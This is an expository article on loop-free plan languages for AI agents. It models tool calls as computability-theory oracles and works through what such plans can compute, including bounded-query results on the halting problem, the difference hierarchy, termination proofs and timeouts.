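# Tool calls as oracles: what a restricted plan language can compute and guarantee once it calls outside programs

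## What does it mean to treat a tool call as an oracle?

An AI agent is a language model coupled to software that acts for a user: it looks up records, edits files, sends messages. Each of these actions goes through a tool, a program that takes some input and returns an answer. In many agents the model chooses one tool call at a time and reads each answer before choosing the next. In others the model first writes a plan, a short program that lays down which tools to call, in what order and under which conditions, and an interpreter then executes it. A plan for a billing assistant, with a customer's name as its input, might look like this:

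```
invoice = call("find_invoice", customer)
status  = call("check_payment", invoice)
if status == "overdue":
    receipt = call("send_reminder", customer, invoice)
    return receipt
else:
    return "nothing to do"
```

The plan has three tool calls and one condition. A reader can tell before it runs that it will call `send_reminder` at most once and use only the three tools it names.

Designers of plan languages leave out loops and recursion (procedures that call themselves) in the hope that a reviewer can learn from the text alone whether a plan will finish, what it may cost and what it could do to the outside world. In a loop-free plan each line runs at most once, so the plan can make no more calls than it has call lines. If the reminder were inside a `while` loop, that limit would no longer hold, and the program might send one reminder, or four hundred, or never stop. No general procedure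 can tell which programs in an ordinary programming language run forever, a result that goes back to Alan Turing's work of 1936.

But most of the work happens outside the plan. The plan's text looks the same whether `find_invoice` is a database lookup, a language model with web access or a million lines of code full of loops. Since 1939, computability theory, the branch of mathematical logic that studies which problems programs can solve, has been able to reason about this situation by treating the outside program as an oracle. An oracle is a black box that answers each question in one step, and the theory assumes nothing about how it works.

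### A small plan language

The language of the billing plan has only these parts:

- Variables such as `invoice`, each of which holds a string of characters, and constants such as `"overdue"`, which are strings spelled out in the plan.
- Copying: `x = y`.
- Tool calls: `x = call("tool", a, b)`, where the arguments are variables or constants. The tool's name is always a constant, so a reviewer can list every tool the plan might use by searching its text.
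- Conditions: `if a == b: ... else: ...`, which test whether two strings are identical.
- `return a`, which ends the plan. Every route through a plan ends in a `return`.

The language has no arithmetic, no "greater than" and no way to join two strings. A plan that needs a total must call a tool, as in `total = call("add", price, shipping)`, and a plan that greets a customer by name needs a tool to assemble the greeting. A practical language would include more operations, but leaving them out makes it clear which work belongs to the plan and which to the tools. Without tools, a plan can return only its input or one of its own constants, so any other string that appears during a run came from a tool.

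### Oracle machines and relative computability

In *Systems of Logic Based on Ordinals*, a thesis published in 1939, Turing (1938) imagined a machine with outside help in solving number-theoretic problems. He called this help "a kind of oracle" and did not explain how it worked. By a number-theoretic problem he meant a question that asks whether, for every number x, there is a number y such that a given simple calculation on x and y gives zero. His "o-machine" follows a table of rules like any Turing machine, except in one internal configuration, called o. When the machine enters o with a formula marked on its tape, it moves to configuration p if the answer to the question coded by the formula is yes, and to configuration t if the answer is no. The oracle determines this move, for which the table has no entry.

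The idea lay mostly unused until Emil Post took it up in *Recursively Enumerable Sets of Positive Integers and Their Decision Problems* (1944). Post described a machine that must decide whether a number n belongs to a set S1 and sometimes submits queries about whether another number m belongs to a set S2. The machine reduces the first problem to the second if it would always reach the correct conclusion when given correct answers to its queries. It can submit only finitely many queries in finite time, and each query generally depends on the answers so far. The billing plan has the same dependence on earlier answers, since `check_payment` receives whatever string `find_invoice` returned. Post also remarked in a footnote that the oracle was a picturesque device and that the "if" of mathematics served the theory better. It is also useful to read a plan as a conditional statement of what it does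 if the tools return particular answers.

In the modern definition, an oracle is a function g from strings to strings. A function f is computable relative to g if one fixed program, able to obtain g(q) for any string q it constructs, halts on every input x and returns f(x). Stephen Kleene gave an equivalent definition by adding the oracle as an extra starting function to the rules that generate the recursive functions. *The Interplay Between Computability and Incomputability* (Soare, 2008) traces this history and explains why the various definitions agree. If g is computable, so is f, because a programmer can replace each call with code for g, but f may be uncomputable if g is.

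Plans usually have several tools, but the definition has a single g. One oracle can represent all the tools if each question begins with the name of the tool it is for. Post similarly observed that reducing a problem to a finite list of sets is no more general than reducing it to one suitably built set.

Turing's and Post's oracles answer only yes or no, while tools return strings. This difference hardly matters for a full programming language, because a program can use a loop to recover a long string from a yes/no oracle, querying the string's length and then each character in turn. A loop-free plan that makes k yes/no calls can distinguish at most 2^k cases, and it cannot assemble a string from the answers on its own. The difference therefore matters for plans, and a tool call is better modeled as an oracle that returns strings.

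An oracle in the classical sense also always responds. A tool is total if it returns an answer on every input and partial if it may run forever on some. For example, `find_invoice` is partial if it responds to an unknown customer by searching until an invoice appears. Returning "none" would count as an answer for that input. An error message also counts as an answer, so a tool can fail constantly and still be total. If a plan calls a partial tool on an input the tool never answers, the plan waits at that line forever, and nothing it can observe distinguishes this from a slow reply.

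### The call tree

All the possible runs of a plan together form a tree, with a node for each tool call and a branch for each possible answer. The billing plan has this one:

```
find_invoice(customer)
├── "A-17" → check_payment("A-17")
│            ├── "overdue" → send_reminder(customer, "A-17")
│            │               └── any answer r → return r
│            └── any other answer → return "nothing to do"
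├── "A-18" → check_payment("A-18")
│            └── (as above, with "A-18")
└── ... one branch for every other string
```

The first node has infinitely many branches because `find_invoice` might return any string, but no path from top to bottom contains more than three calls. A program with loops can lack such a limit even if every run ends. For example, if a program gets a number n from a tool and then makes n more calls, no fixed limit holds for every run because n can be arbitrarily large.

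The shape of the tree depends only on the text of the plan. The tools determine which path a run takes. As a result the tree contains paths that a particular tool would never produce, as this fragment illustrates:

```
x = call("exchange_rate", "EUR")
y = call("exchange_rate", "EUR")
if x == y:
    return "steady"
else:
    return "moved"
```

With an oracle of Turing's kind, the two answers always match, so an optimiser could safely replace the second call with `y = x`. The tree still has a path for "moved", and with a live exchange rate, some run will eventually take it. Replacing the second call would then change what the plan does.

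### Where real tools differ from oracles

Turing said only one thing about the nature of his oracle, that it "cannot be a machine", but a tool is a machine. Soare presumes that Turing added this restriction because a mechanical oracle could become part of the program that consults it. For everyday computing, Soare drops the restriction and treats a laptop with a web connection as an oracle machine, because the web is too large or too inconvenient to build into the laptop's program. The reason for keeping tools outside a plan is stronger, because the plan language could not express most of them, least of all a Python interpreter, which runs any program it receives.

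Oracles also answer instantly, while every tool takes time to run. Counting a call as one step doesn't affect what a plan can compute, but it leaves out nearly everything that determines how long the plan takes.

A more serious difference is that a tool, unlike an oracle, can give wrong answers. If `check_payment` wrongly returns "overdue", the billing plan sends a reminder to someone who has paid. The theory has allowed for wrong answers from early on, though. In one argument, Post ran a reduction on answers that might be false. He answered each question "is m in S?" with "no" unless m had already appeared among the first N members of a list of S. He reasoned that the machine would either continue with a wrong answer or stop. Once N is large enough, all the answers on the correct path are right, and the run is the same as it would be with a true oracle. A wrong answer takes a run down another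 branch, and a loop-free plan has all its branches laid out in advance.

A tool's answers can also change between calls. Soare describes a trader whose fixed program consults market prices that update every minute, and models the market as a sequence of oracles, one snapshot for each moment. A plan that makes several calls may therefore get answers from different snapshots. In the billing example, the customer might pay after `check_payment` returns but before `send_reminder` runs. The plan would then send a mistaken reminder even though both tools worked correctly.

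### Stochastic and agentic oracles

When the tool is itself a language model, the same query can return different answers even if nothing in the world has changed. *AI-Oracle Machines for Intelligent Computing* (Wang, 2024) proposes using AI models as oracles, while noting that they are not guaranteed to be correct. *Token Complexity Theory for AI-Augmented Computing* (Wang, 2026) formalizes the idea as a stochastic oracle, a family of probability distributions with one distribution D(q) for each query string q. A call with q draws its response from D(q) and still counts as a single step for the calling machine. A classical oracle is the special case in which each D(q) puts all its weight on one string.

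A later paper, *Computing with Agentic Oracles* (Wang, 2026), calls such an oracle stationary when every call with the same query q draws from the same distribution D(q). The oracle can route a query among several models, or retrieve documents before it generates a response, and still be stationary as long as D(q) does not change.

An agentic oracle can also pursue a goal autonomously, access an environment such as a codebase or a database, or do both. Wang's definition gives it a hidden state h, which can persist between calls, alongside the environment's state e. The query q and the states h and e determine a probability distribution over pairs (r, h′), where r is the response and h′ is the next hidden state. The caller receives only r. For example, if a plan calls a coding agent twice with the query "fix the failing test", the first response may report a repair and the second may report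 that no test is failing, because the first call changed the files.

An agentic oracle behaves from outside like a stationary one if it has only one possible hidden state, no changing environment affects it except through the query, and its mechanism and resources stay the same between calls. Few tools with write access will meet those conditions. Wang's paper also covers only deterministic environments, in which the same action in the same state always has the same result. It classes a live web service, where identical reads may differ and writes may time out, as stochastic, so its theorems don't cover many of the tools that agents use today. Both of Wang's definitions also require totality, meaning that every call ends with a response, so anyone modeling a tool that hangs has to add that possibility.

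### Randomness and computable functions

Random answers do not let a plan compute anything new, provided a program can compute their odds. Karel de Leeuw, Edward Moore, Claude Shannon and Norman Shapiro proved this in 1956. Rumyantsev and Shen (2013), in *Probabilistic Constructions of Computable Objects*, give the modern statement: if a probabilistic Turing machine outputs some particular infinite sequence with positive probability, that sequence is computable. The result also covers functions, since the values f(0), f(1), f(2) and so on form a sequence.

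The argument is simplest for a machine that tosses fair coins and returns the right value f(x) with probability above one half. A deterministic program can simulate the machine on all strings of coin tosses, in order of length, and add up the probability of each output. Eventually one output's total exceeds one half, and that output must be f(x), because the wrong outputs together have probability below one half. If the machine succeeds with a smaller but positive probability, there is some finite sequence of initial tosses after which it succeeds with probability above one half, and the deterministic program can have that sequence built in.

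The proviso about the odds matters because a machine that keeps tossing a coin can estimate its chance of heads more and more accurately, even if that chance is a noncomputable number. Phillips, in *Computability and Probabilistic machines*, states the other half of the 1956 theorem: with such a coin, a machine can enumerate sets that no deterministic machine can. Wang's definitions put no such condition on D(q), so it could assign all its probability to the correct solution to an unsolvable problem. The 1956 result therefore applies to a stochastic oracle only when some program can compute D(q) from q. A language model with fixed weights and fixed sampling settings meets this condition because its output probabilities are computed.

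The theorem also concerns tasks with exactly one right output for each input. When many outputs are acceptable, a randomized program can do things that no deterministic program can. For example, tossing coins produces a noncomputable sequence with probability one, which no deterministic program can do. *Linear list-approximation for short programs* (2013) shows that less trivial tasks of this kind exist even for finite objects, and that very few random bits can be enough. The 1956 paper explicitly draws no conclusion about speed.

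None of this makes a random tool reliable. The proof takes a vote over all the machine's possible coin tosses and assumes that most of them lead to the right answer. A plan that calls a language model ten times and has another tool pick the most common answer does something weaker. Wang points out that errors can correlate across calls, so the ten answers may be far from independent.

### Results that hold whatever the tool does

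Despite these differences, the oracle model is worth keeping because some of its theorems don't depend on the oracle being good. Turing proved the first of them in the passage that introduced o-machines. No o-machine can determine, from the description of an arbitrary o-machine, whether that machine goes on printing 0s and 1s forever. If one could, another o-machine could list all the machines that do print forever and, for each n, print the opposite of the nth digit of the nth machine. This new machine also prints forever, so it appears somewhere on the list, say in place K. Its Kth digit would then have to be the opposite of itself, which is impossible.

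Turing carried this argument over directly from his 1936 paper, because no step of it depends on how the oracle works. The same reasoning applies to halting, which matters for reviewing agents. No reviewing program can determine in general which programs with loops and tool calls will finish, even if it can call all the same tools. Giving the reviewer better tools does not remove the case for a restricted plan language.

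In Soare's account, a run that halts has consulted only a finite part of its oracle, and any other oracle that agrees on that part gives the same result. For the billing plan, the input and a log of two or three answers therefore determine the returned string. An auditor can replace the tools with the log and replay the run. This works whether the answers came from a database, a sampled model or an agent with hidden state, as long as the log keeps them in the order they came rather than storing one answer per question.

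A theorem that covers every tool establishes nothing specific to any one of them. The call tree shows that the billing plan sends no reminder unless `check_payment` returns "overdue". To conclude that the invoice really was overdue, we also need the tool's contract, which states what the tool requires of its inputs and guarantees about its outputs, and someone has to check that the tool meets it. The theorems also assume that a tool influences the run only through the string it returns. That assumption fails for a tool that takes a piece of the plan as an argument and runs it a thousand times.

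## What can a loop-free plan compute once it can call tools?

A plan without tools can only return its input or a constant, but one suitable tool lets it compute anything a program can compute. Most tools add far less, and how much they add depends on how many calls the plan can make.

### One call to a universal tool

A universal tool runs any program it receives. Let `run` be such a tool: it takes the text of a program p and an input x, runs p on x and returns the output. If p never halts on x, `run` never answers. A Python interpreter is a universal tool if we ignore its limits on memory. This plan calls `run` once:

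```
return call("run", p, x)
```

In the small language this takes two lines, `y = call("run", p, x)` and `return y`. Here x is the plan's input, and p stands for the text of some program, which the plan contains as a constant.

Plans of this form can compute every partial computable function. These are the functions that some program computes, including those that have no value on some inputs because the program runs forever there. Given a program for such a function f, a plan can contain the program's text as the constant p, because the text is a finite string. Where f has a value, p halts with that value and the plan returns it. Where f has no value, p runs forever, so `run` never returns and neither does the plan.

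For example, let f(x) be the smallest prime number above x. An ordinary program would find it with nested loops that test one candidate after another. A plan can contain that program as a string constant and remain loop-free, because the plan language treats it like any other string, such as `"overdue"`. If the program p is a second input rather than a constant, a single plan can compute any partial computable function.

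A plan that calls only computable tools can compute only partial computable functions, because an ordinary program can simulate the plan line by line and run the tool's own program at each call. If a tool's program runs forever on the arguments it is given, the plan and the simulation both run forever.

Together, the two arguments show that loop-free plans with `run` and any other computable tools compute exactly the partial computable functions. Neither a second call to `run` nor loops in the plan language would enlarge this class, since the simulation also works for a language with loops. Leaving out loops therefore does not limit what an agent can compute if one of its tools is an interpreter.

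### What a tool computes and what is computable relative to it

A loop-free plan can compute whatever its tool computes, because it can call the tool and return the answer. It does not follow that the plan can compute everything that is computable *relative to* its tool, which includes whatever a program with loops could compute by calling the tool repeatedly. With `run` the two are the same, since `run` can already execute any such program. With a weaker tool, a program with loops can compute things that the plan cannot.

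Suppose a plan's inputs and constants are whole numbers in decimal notation, and its only tool is `succ`, which adds one, so that `succ("7")` is `"8"`. Then after j calls, every variable holds a number of the form v + i, where v is an input or constant and i is at most j. This holds when j = 0. Copying a variable or testing a condition creates no new numbers, and a call to `succ` adds one to both i and j. A plan with k call lines can therefore return only numbers of the form v + i with i at most k.

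No such plan, however long, can add every pair of inputs correctly. Let c be the largest constant in the plan, or 0 if it has none, and suppose both inputs equal c + k + 1. The correct sum is 2c + 2k + 2, but the largest number the plan can return is c + 2k + 1.

An `add` tool lets a loop-free plan add numbers but not multiply them in general. Each call to `add` can at most double the largest number so far, so a plan with k calls can multiply that number by at most 2^k, and the square of a large enough input is bigger than that. Even with a `multiply` tool as well, a plan cannot compute 2^x for every x.

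A loop that can repeat any number of times changes the situation entirely. With `succ` as its only tool, this program adds x and y:

```
total = x
count = "0"
while count != y:
    total = call("succ", total)
    count = call("succ", count)
return total
```

A program with such loops can also subtract one from a number n by counting up from 0 and keeping the last number before n. It can then do everything a counter machine does, which is add one, subtract one and test for zero. Counter machines are as powerful as Turing machines, so programs with `succ` and unbounded loops can compute every computable function, while loop-free plans with `succ` cannot add two numbers.

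The argument about `succ` assumes that each call does a fixed, small amount of work. A plan can exceed the limit if it calls a tool that runs loops for it or stores values between calls.

### Asking all the questions at once

The limits are easiest to measure for a tool that answers only yes or no, such as one that checks whether an address is on a blocklist. Such a tool is an oracle for a set A, and each call checks whether a string is in A. Suppose a plan can also call any total computable tools, for example to assemble questions or do arithmetic, but we count only its calls to the yes/no tool.

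A plan can use one answer to choose the next question. In this fragment, each tool answers yes or no:

```
a = call("is_overdue", invoice)
if a == "yes":
    b = call("was_reminded", invoice)
else:
    b = call("has_credit", invoice)
```

Every run makes two of the three calls. A different plan could make all three at the start and ignore the answer it did not need. It would make one more call, but no call would have to wait for an earlier answer.

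The same change works for any number of questions. If a plan sends the tool at most k questions on any run, its call tree, restricted to those questions, has at most one node at the top, two below it, four below those and so on, for a total of at most 1 + 2 + 4 + ... + 2^(k−1) = 2^k − 1. For each node, the new plan computes the question the old plan would send if the earlier answers led to that node. It sends all these questions to the tool together, then follows the actual answers down the tree. Three successive questions become at most seven simultaneous ones, and ten become at most 1,023.

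*Gems in the Field of Bounded Queries*, Gasarch's survey of how many oracle calls a problem requires, states this as a lemma, on the condition that the original method finishes even if some answers are wrong. The new plan needs this condition because it explores every branch, including those that the true answers never reach, and a partial tool on one of those branches could leave it waiting forever. In a loop-free plan whose tools are all total, every branch finishes, so the condition always holds.

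For a real agent, a tool call made ahead of time must also be harmless. The agent should not call `send_reminder` early just to have its answer ready.

This approach does not work for tools that return arbitrary strings. To ask its second question in advance, the billing plan would have to call `check_payment` on every possible invoice number. If each call has only r possible answers, with r at least 2, a plan that asks k questions in sequence still has a finite tree of possible questions. The tree contains at most 1 + r + ... + r^(k−1) questions, which is 111 for three questions with ten possible answers each. With unlimited answers there is no such bound, even for a plan that makes only two calls.

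A plan can return g(g(x)) for every tool g, but no method can do so if it asks g only a finite list of questions prepared from x alone. We can assume the list includes x, since adding it gives the method more information. Some string s is missing from the list, however long it is. Choose a g for which g(x) is s. The answers to the listed questions don't determine g(s), which could be "a" or "b". The method returns the same result in both cases, so it is wrong in one of them.

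### Reductions as kinds of plan

Computability theory has names for the different ways of using a yes/no oracle. Each is a kind of reduction from the set L that a plan must decide to the set A whose membership questions the oracle answers. Post's 1944 paper introduced several of these reductions.

| Reduction of L to A | Questions about A | What it requires of a plan |
|---|---|---|
| Many-one | One, whose answer is also the final answer | A single call to the oracle, with nothing after it |
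| Bounded truth-table | At most n, with the same n for every input, none of them dependent on an answer | No loops |
| Truth-table | A finite list that a program computes from the input, and that may be longer for some inputs | A loop whose length does not depend on the answers |
| Turing | Any finite number, each of which may depend on earlier answers | Unbounded loops |

A many-one reduction consists of a total computable function f such that x is in L exactly when f(x) is in A. As a plan, it has two calls:

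```
q = call("f", x)
return call("A", q)
```

A truth-table reduction is named for the table it uses to combine answers. From the input x, a program computes a list of questions y1, ..., ym and a table that gives a final yes or no for each of the 2^m combinations of answers, including combinations that never occur. The reduction is bounded if the number of questions never exceeds some fixed n, whatever the input.

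Loop-free plans with an oracle for A and total computable tools decide exactly the sets that have a bounded truth-table reduction to A. Every set that such a plan decides has such a reduction, because the argument above turns k successive questions into at most 2^k − 1 simultaneous ones. Conversely, if a set has a reduction that uses at most n questions, a plan can decide it with n lines that prepare the questions, n lines that put them to the oracle, and a last line that looks up the result in the truth table. All the tools this plan calls, except the oracle, are total and computable.

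Unlike programs with loops, loop-free plans can't send more questions to a tool when the input is longer. The addition example had the same limitation on calls to `succ`.

### Seven programs and three questions

The standard example of asking an oracle fewer questions uses the halting problem. Let HALT be the set of programs that eventually halt when run without input, and let `halts` be a yes/no tool that always correctly answers whether a program is in HALT. No computable tool can do this, so `halts` is imaginary, but we can use it to state precisely how useful a few bits of outside information are.

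Three calls to `halts` are enough to find out which of seven programs halt, so we don't need a separate call for each program. Gasarch's survey opens with a larger example, in which ten questions are enough for 1,000 programs. Gasarch credits the discovery to Richard Beigel, Louise Hay and James Owings, who made it independently in the early 1980s.

The method turns "do at least m of these seven programs halt?" into a question about whether a single program halts. A tool can write a new program that runs all seven side by side, one step of each in turn, and halts as soon as m of them have halted. The new program halts exactly when at least m of the seven do, so one call to `halts` answers the question. Writing the new program is easy and always finishes, since the tool only has to produce text.

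The number that halt is somewhere from 0 to 7, which makes eight possibilities, and three yes/no answers can separate eight cases by repeated halving:

```
at least 4?
├── yes → at least 6?
│         ├── yes → at least 7?  (yes: 7, no: 6)
│         └── no  → at least 5?  (yes: 5, no: 4)
└── no  → at least 2?
          ├── yes → at least 3?  (yes: 3, no: 2)
          └── no  → at least 1?  (yes: 1, no: 0)
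```

As a plan, the whole method is loop-free:

```
q1 = call("next_question", programs)
a1 = call("halts", q1)
q2 = call("next_question", programs, a1)
a2 = call("halts", q2)
q3 = call("next_question", programs, a1, a2)
a3 = call("halts", q3)
n  = call("total", a1, a2, a3)
return call("run_until", n, programs)
```

The tool `next_question` picks m from the tree above and writes the corresponding program. At the end, `run_until` runs all seven programs side by side until n of them have halted, then returns the names of those n. If n is 3, for example, it stops once three programs have halted, because the other four never will.

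The last step produces the saving, but it can fail if `halts` gives a wrong answer. Suppose three programs halt. If the error makes n equal to 4, `run_until` waits forever for a fourth. If it makes n equal to 2, `run_until` stops after two programs halt and wrongly reports that the third never will.

Without a partial tool like `run_until`, the saving disappears. Gasarch proves that a method which finishes whatever answers it receives needs n questions to determine which of n programs halt, for any yes/no oracle. Suppose such a method used only six questions for seven programs. We could run it, without the oracle, on all 64 possible sequences of answers and list the results, of which there are at most 64. Seven programs have 128 possible patterns of halting and not halting, so at least one pattern is missing from the list. We can then write seven programs that each carry out this calculation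 for the same seven programs and find the first missing pattern. Each program halts exactly when that pattern has a "yes" in its own position. The recursion theorem, a standard result, guarantees that programs can refer to their own text like this. The true pattern for these seven programs is then the missing one, so the method gets them wrong.

Partial tools also have a limit. Three questions are enough to determine which of seven programs halt, but no method can do this for every group of eight, even by asking a different yes/no oracle. Gasarch's *Bounded Queries in Computability Theory* gives a full proof for the smallest case, showing that one question is not enough for every pair of programs.

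Suppose a method could do this. We can run it twice without the oracle, assuming the answer "yes" in one run and "no" in the other. One of the runs finishes with the correct result for both programs. The other may finish with a wrong result or never finish. We could then try to find out whether x halts by searching for a y for which both runs finish and agree about x. Their shared answer about x must be true, because one of the runs is correct. If the search succeeds for every x, it solves the halting problem, which is impossible.

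If instead the search fails for some program x0, then for every y at most one of the two runs can finish with the true answer about x0, because if both did, they would agree. That run is the correct one, so its answer about y is also correct. A program with the answer for x0 built in could then determine whether any given y halts, which is also impossible.

The number of questions also depends on whether a method can use earlier answers to choose later questions. If it must put all its questions to `halts` at once, it needs seven for seven programs. With an oracle that gives any single binary digit of the number of programs that halt, it would need only three simultaneous questions, one for each digit, before the call to `run_until`. Two oracles that can solve the same problems with unlimited questions may therefore need different numbers of questions to solve them.

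The same example shows that 2^k − 1 is the best possible bound in general. Suppose we want to know only whether an even number of the seven programs halt. Three successive questions give the number that halt, without `run_until`. Gasarch proves that six simultaneous questions to `halts` cannot decide whether that number is even, so all seven questions from spreading out the tree are needed.

### How far the halting oracle can take a loop-free plan

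For yes/no problems, the exact measure of what a plan gains from `halts` is the number of times a program without that oracle might have to revise its guess.

A program can guess whether another program p halts by starting with "no", running p, and changing the guess to "yes" if p halts. It changes its guess at most once, although it may never determine that a "no" is final. To guess whether p halts and a third program q does not, it also starts with "no". It changes to "yes" if p halts while q is still running, and back to "no" if q halts later, so it needs at most two changes.

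A set belongs to level n of the difference hierarchy, or Ershov hierarchy, if some program can make guesses about whether an input is in the set that start at "no", change at most n times on each input and end up correct. Level 1 consists of the computably enumerable sets, whose members a program can list. Level 2 consists of the differences between two such sets, which give the hierarchy its name, and higher levels combine several differences. *Approximating approximate reasoning* (2021) traces the definition to Putnam and Gold, and cites Yuri Ershov's proof that each level contains sets that the level below it lacks.

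*What Can Postselection on Halting Decide?* (Farhat and Didehvar, 2026) gives a short proof that the number of changes of guess corresponds to the number of questions. The two numbers match because the first guess may be either "yes" or "no". Suppose a method puts n simultaneous questions to `halts`. A program without the oracle can use provisional answers, as in Post's argument. It answers "no" for each program that has not halted within t steps and "yes" for the others, then looks up the result in the method's table. As t grows, each of the n answers can change only once, from "no" to "yes", so the result changes at most n times and ends up correct.

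Conversely, suppose a program produces guesses that change at most n times. For each j from 1 to n, another program can follow the guesses and halt when it reaches the jth change. Calling `halts` on these n programs shows how many changes will occur. The first guess was right exactly when that number is even.

When a plan can choose each question based on earlier answers, k questions correspond to 2^k − 1 changes. A program can again imitate the plan with provisional answers, which it gets by running each program the plan asks about for t steps. The k answers form a binary number, with 0 for "no", 1 for "yes" and the first answer on the left. When an answer changes from 0 to 1 as t grows, the later questions may change and their answers may go back to 0, but the number still goes up, which can happen at most 2^k − 1 times. Conversely, if there are at most 2^k − 1 changes, a plan can find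 the number of changes with k questions by repeatedly halving the 2^k possibilities, as it did for the seven programs.

Beigel, Gasarch and Hay established this relationship between successive questions and levels in *Bounded query classes and the difference hierarchy* (1989). They wrote that the two hierarchies interleave "in a logarithmic way". A plan needs about one more question each time the number of permitted changes doubles.

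A loop-free plan has a fixed number of lines, so it can ask at most some fixed number k of questions. It can decide only sets at some finite level of the hierarchy, and a long enough plan can reach any finite level. Adding partial tools does not change this. The binary counting argument works even if some wrong sequences of answers would make a tool run forever, because the program can start guessing as soon as one imitation of the plan returns a result, and keep its last guess while other imitations run without returning. `run_until` reduced the number of questions needed to identify which programs halt, but it does not reduce the number needed when the output is a single yes or no. This is a special property of the halting oracle. Gasarch describes another oracle for which one question with a partial tool decides a set that no fixed number of questions can decide if the method must finish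 even after wrong answers.

Some sets that are computable from the halting oracle lie above every finite level. One of them, a small extension of the seven-programs example, is the set of finite lists of programs in which an even number of the programs halt. A program with a loop can call `halts` on each program in the list and count the ones that halt. A loop-free plan can handle lists of seven programs with three questions, and a longer plan can handle lists of 700 with ten, but no single plan can handle lists of every length. If one could, its questions could be replaced by some fixed number n of simultaneous questions, and Gasarch's theorem shows that n simultaneous questions are not enough for lists of n + 1 programs.

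This problem does have a truth-table reduction, because the length of the list determines how many questions to ask. *A bounded jump for the bounded Turing degrees* (2010) restates the known result that a set has a truth-table reduction to HALT exactly when a computable function of the input limits the number of changes of guess. Some sets that can be decided by calling `halts` have no truth-table reduction, and Farhat and Didehvar construct one by diagonalization. On input e, their procedure calls `halts` to check whether program e halts on input e. If it does, the procedure runs it. If the output describes a list of questions and a table, the procedure puts those questions to `halts`, looks up the result in the table and returns the opposite. In every other case, it returns "no". The procedure always finishes, but no truth-table reduction decides the same set, because the procedure returns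 the opposite of any such reduction's answer on the reduction's own number. The number of questions is finite on every input, but a program cannot compute it before the first answer arrives.

All these limits apply even to a plan that has both `halts` and the universal tool `run`, as long as programs inside `run` cannot call `halts`. The plan then has one tool with unlimited loops and another with the answers to halting questions, but only the plan itself can pass strings between them, and it can do so only a fixed number of times. If programs inside the interpreter can also call `halts`, the one-line plan from the beginning works again:

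```
return call("run_with_halts", p, x)
```

The constant p can now be a program that calls `halts` inside a loop, so one call can compute any function computable relative to the halting oracle. The same holds for any other tool. What a loop-free plan can compute therefore depends on its tools and on whether they can call one another.

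## Does a plan that calls tools still always finish?

A loop-free plan finishes on every input if every tool call it makes returns an answer. This theorem covers tools that take and return plain data, like all the tools so far. Tools that run all or part of a plan they receive need a separate proof.

We prove the theorem by following a run line by line. Each line copies a string, compares two strings, returns or calls a tool. The first three take one step each, and we assume that every call finishes. After any line except a `return`, the run moves to a later line, because the language has no way to jump back. A plan with n lines therefore reaches a `return` after running at most n of them. The proof uses the assumption only for calls the plan makes during a run, so a plan may use a partial tool and still always finish if it never sends that tool an input on which the tool hangs.

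Liu (2026), in *λ_A*, proves a similar theorem for a small formal language that describes agents. The language includes a loop, limited to n rounds, in which a language model picks a tool and reads the result. Liu shows that the loop ends within n rounds, assuming that each call to a model or tool ends. The limit of n applies when each round starts at most one further round. If each round could start two, the loop would still end, but it could take up to 2^n − 1 rounds.

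### Lists and streams

Practical plan languages often let a plan do something for each item in a list. The language of *SPA* (2026), a security system for agents, supports iteration and branching but excludes arbitrary computation in conditions. We can add a similar loop to the small language:

```
customers = call("list_customers", region)
for c in customers:
    invoices = call("list_invoices", c)
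    for i in invoices:
        status = call("check_payment", i)
return "done"
```

The interpreter receives the complete list before the loop starts and runs the body once for each item, and the body cannot change the list. A plan with such loops still always finishes if every call returns. When loops are nested, the innermost body has no loops, so it finishes, and running it once for each item also finishes. The body of the outer loop therefore finishes too, and the same reasoning applies to any depth of nesting.

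However, a reviewer can no longer read a limit on the number of calls from the plan's text. If a region has 1,000 customers with 1,000 invoices each, the plan makes a million calls to `check_payment`, plus 1,001 to fetch the lists. If the region has no customers, the plan makes one call. Every path through the call tree ends, but the paths have no maximum length.

The proof also requires every list to be finite, but a live feed of support messages has no last item. If the tool waits for the whole feed before it returns, the call never returns. If the interpreter starts the loop when the first message arrives, each request for the next message may succeed, but the loop will still never end.

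*Elementary Strong Functional Programming* (Turner, 1995) proposed a language in which every program terminates. It dealt with this problem by separating data, which is finite, from codata, which may be infinite, such as an endless stream of requests to an operating system. A program can recurse over data but not over codata. The corresponding rule for plans is that `for` accepts only finished lists, so a plan has to request, say, the next 100 messages. On a live feed even this request can hang, because the 100th message may never arrive. Turner's rules guarantee that a stream always produces its next item, but a plan language can't guarantee that customers will send more messages.

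### Why no program can check every tool

No program can check the theorem's premise for every tool by examining the tool's code, which limits how useful the theorem is to a reviewer. Suppose a checker could decide whether any given program is total. Given a program p, we could write a new program that ignores its input, runs p and then returns 0. The new program is total exactly when p halts, so the checker would solve the halting problem. Open Logic Project's *Totality is Undecidable* gives essentially this argument.

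Deciding totality is harder than the halting problem. With the imaginary tool `halts`, a reviewer could test a program on one input after another and would eventually find an input on which it hangs, if there is one. If there isn't, the search never ends. No procedure that uses `halts` can decide totality for every program.

To see why, let P be a program that can itself call `halts`. We can write an ordinary program V that takes a log as input. The log should describe a complete run of P, with every answer from `halts` and, for each "yes", the number of steps the queried program took to halt. V can check everything in the log except the "no" answers. If it finds a mistake, it returns. Otherwise it runs all the programs that supposedly never halt, side by side, and returns if one of them halts.

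If P finishes, V runs forever on the correct log of P's run. If P never finishes, every log contains a mistake or a false "no", so V returns on every log. So V is total exactly when P never finishes. If a checker could use `halts` to decide totality, a program that calls `halts` could decide whether P finishes, which Turing's argument about oracle machines rules out.

Logicians classify problems like these by the form of the question. A program halts if there is a number of steps after which it stops. It is total if *for every* input *there is* such a number. Questions of the second form make up the class Π⁰₂, and Turing's number-theoretic problems have the same form. *On the Hardness of Almost-Sure Termination* (Kaminski and Katoen, 2015) cites the standard result that totality is Π⁰₂-complete, so every problem in the class reduces to it. To reduce the question of whether every x has a y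 that passes some simple test, we write a program that takes x and tries y = 0, 1, 2 and so on until one passes. This program is total exactly when every x has such a y.

The designer of a plan language can still assume that its tools are total, prove it for each tool or enforce it from outside. Liu assumes it. Turner's language provides proofs, because its compiler accepts a recursive call only on a part of the original argument, such as a branch of a tree. Turner estimated that about 80% of ordinary algorithms already had this form. Quicksort doesn't, but a tree-based sort that makes exactly the same comparisons does. A proof of this kind covers the tool's code but not the network or the server, and the author of a plan often can't see the code.

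Enforcement works for any code. An interpreter can count a tool's steps and stop the tool at a set limit. The caller cannot count a remote tool's steps, so it has to set a time limit instead.

### Timeouts

A timeout of T seconds turns a tool g into one that returns g's answer if it arrives within T seconds and the string `"timeout"` otherwise. The new tool always returns, so the termination theorem applies. A loop-free plan with k call lines spends at most kT seconds waiting for tools.

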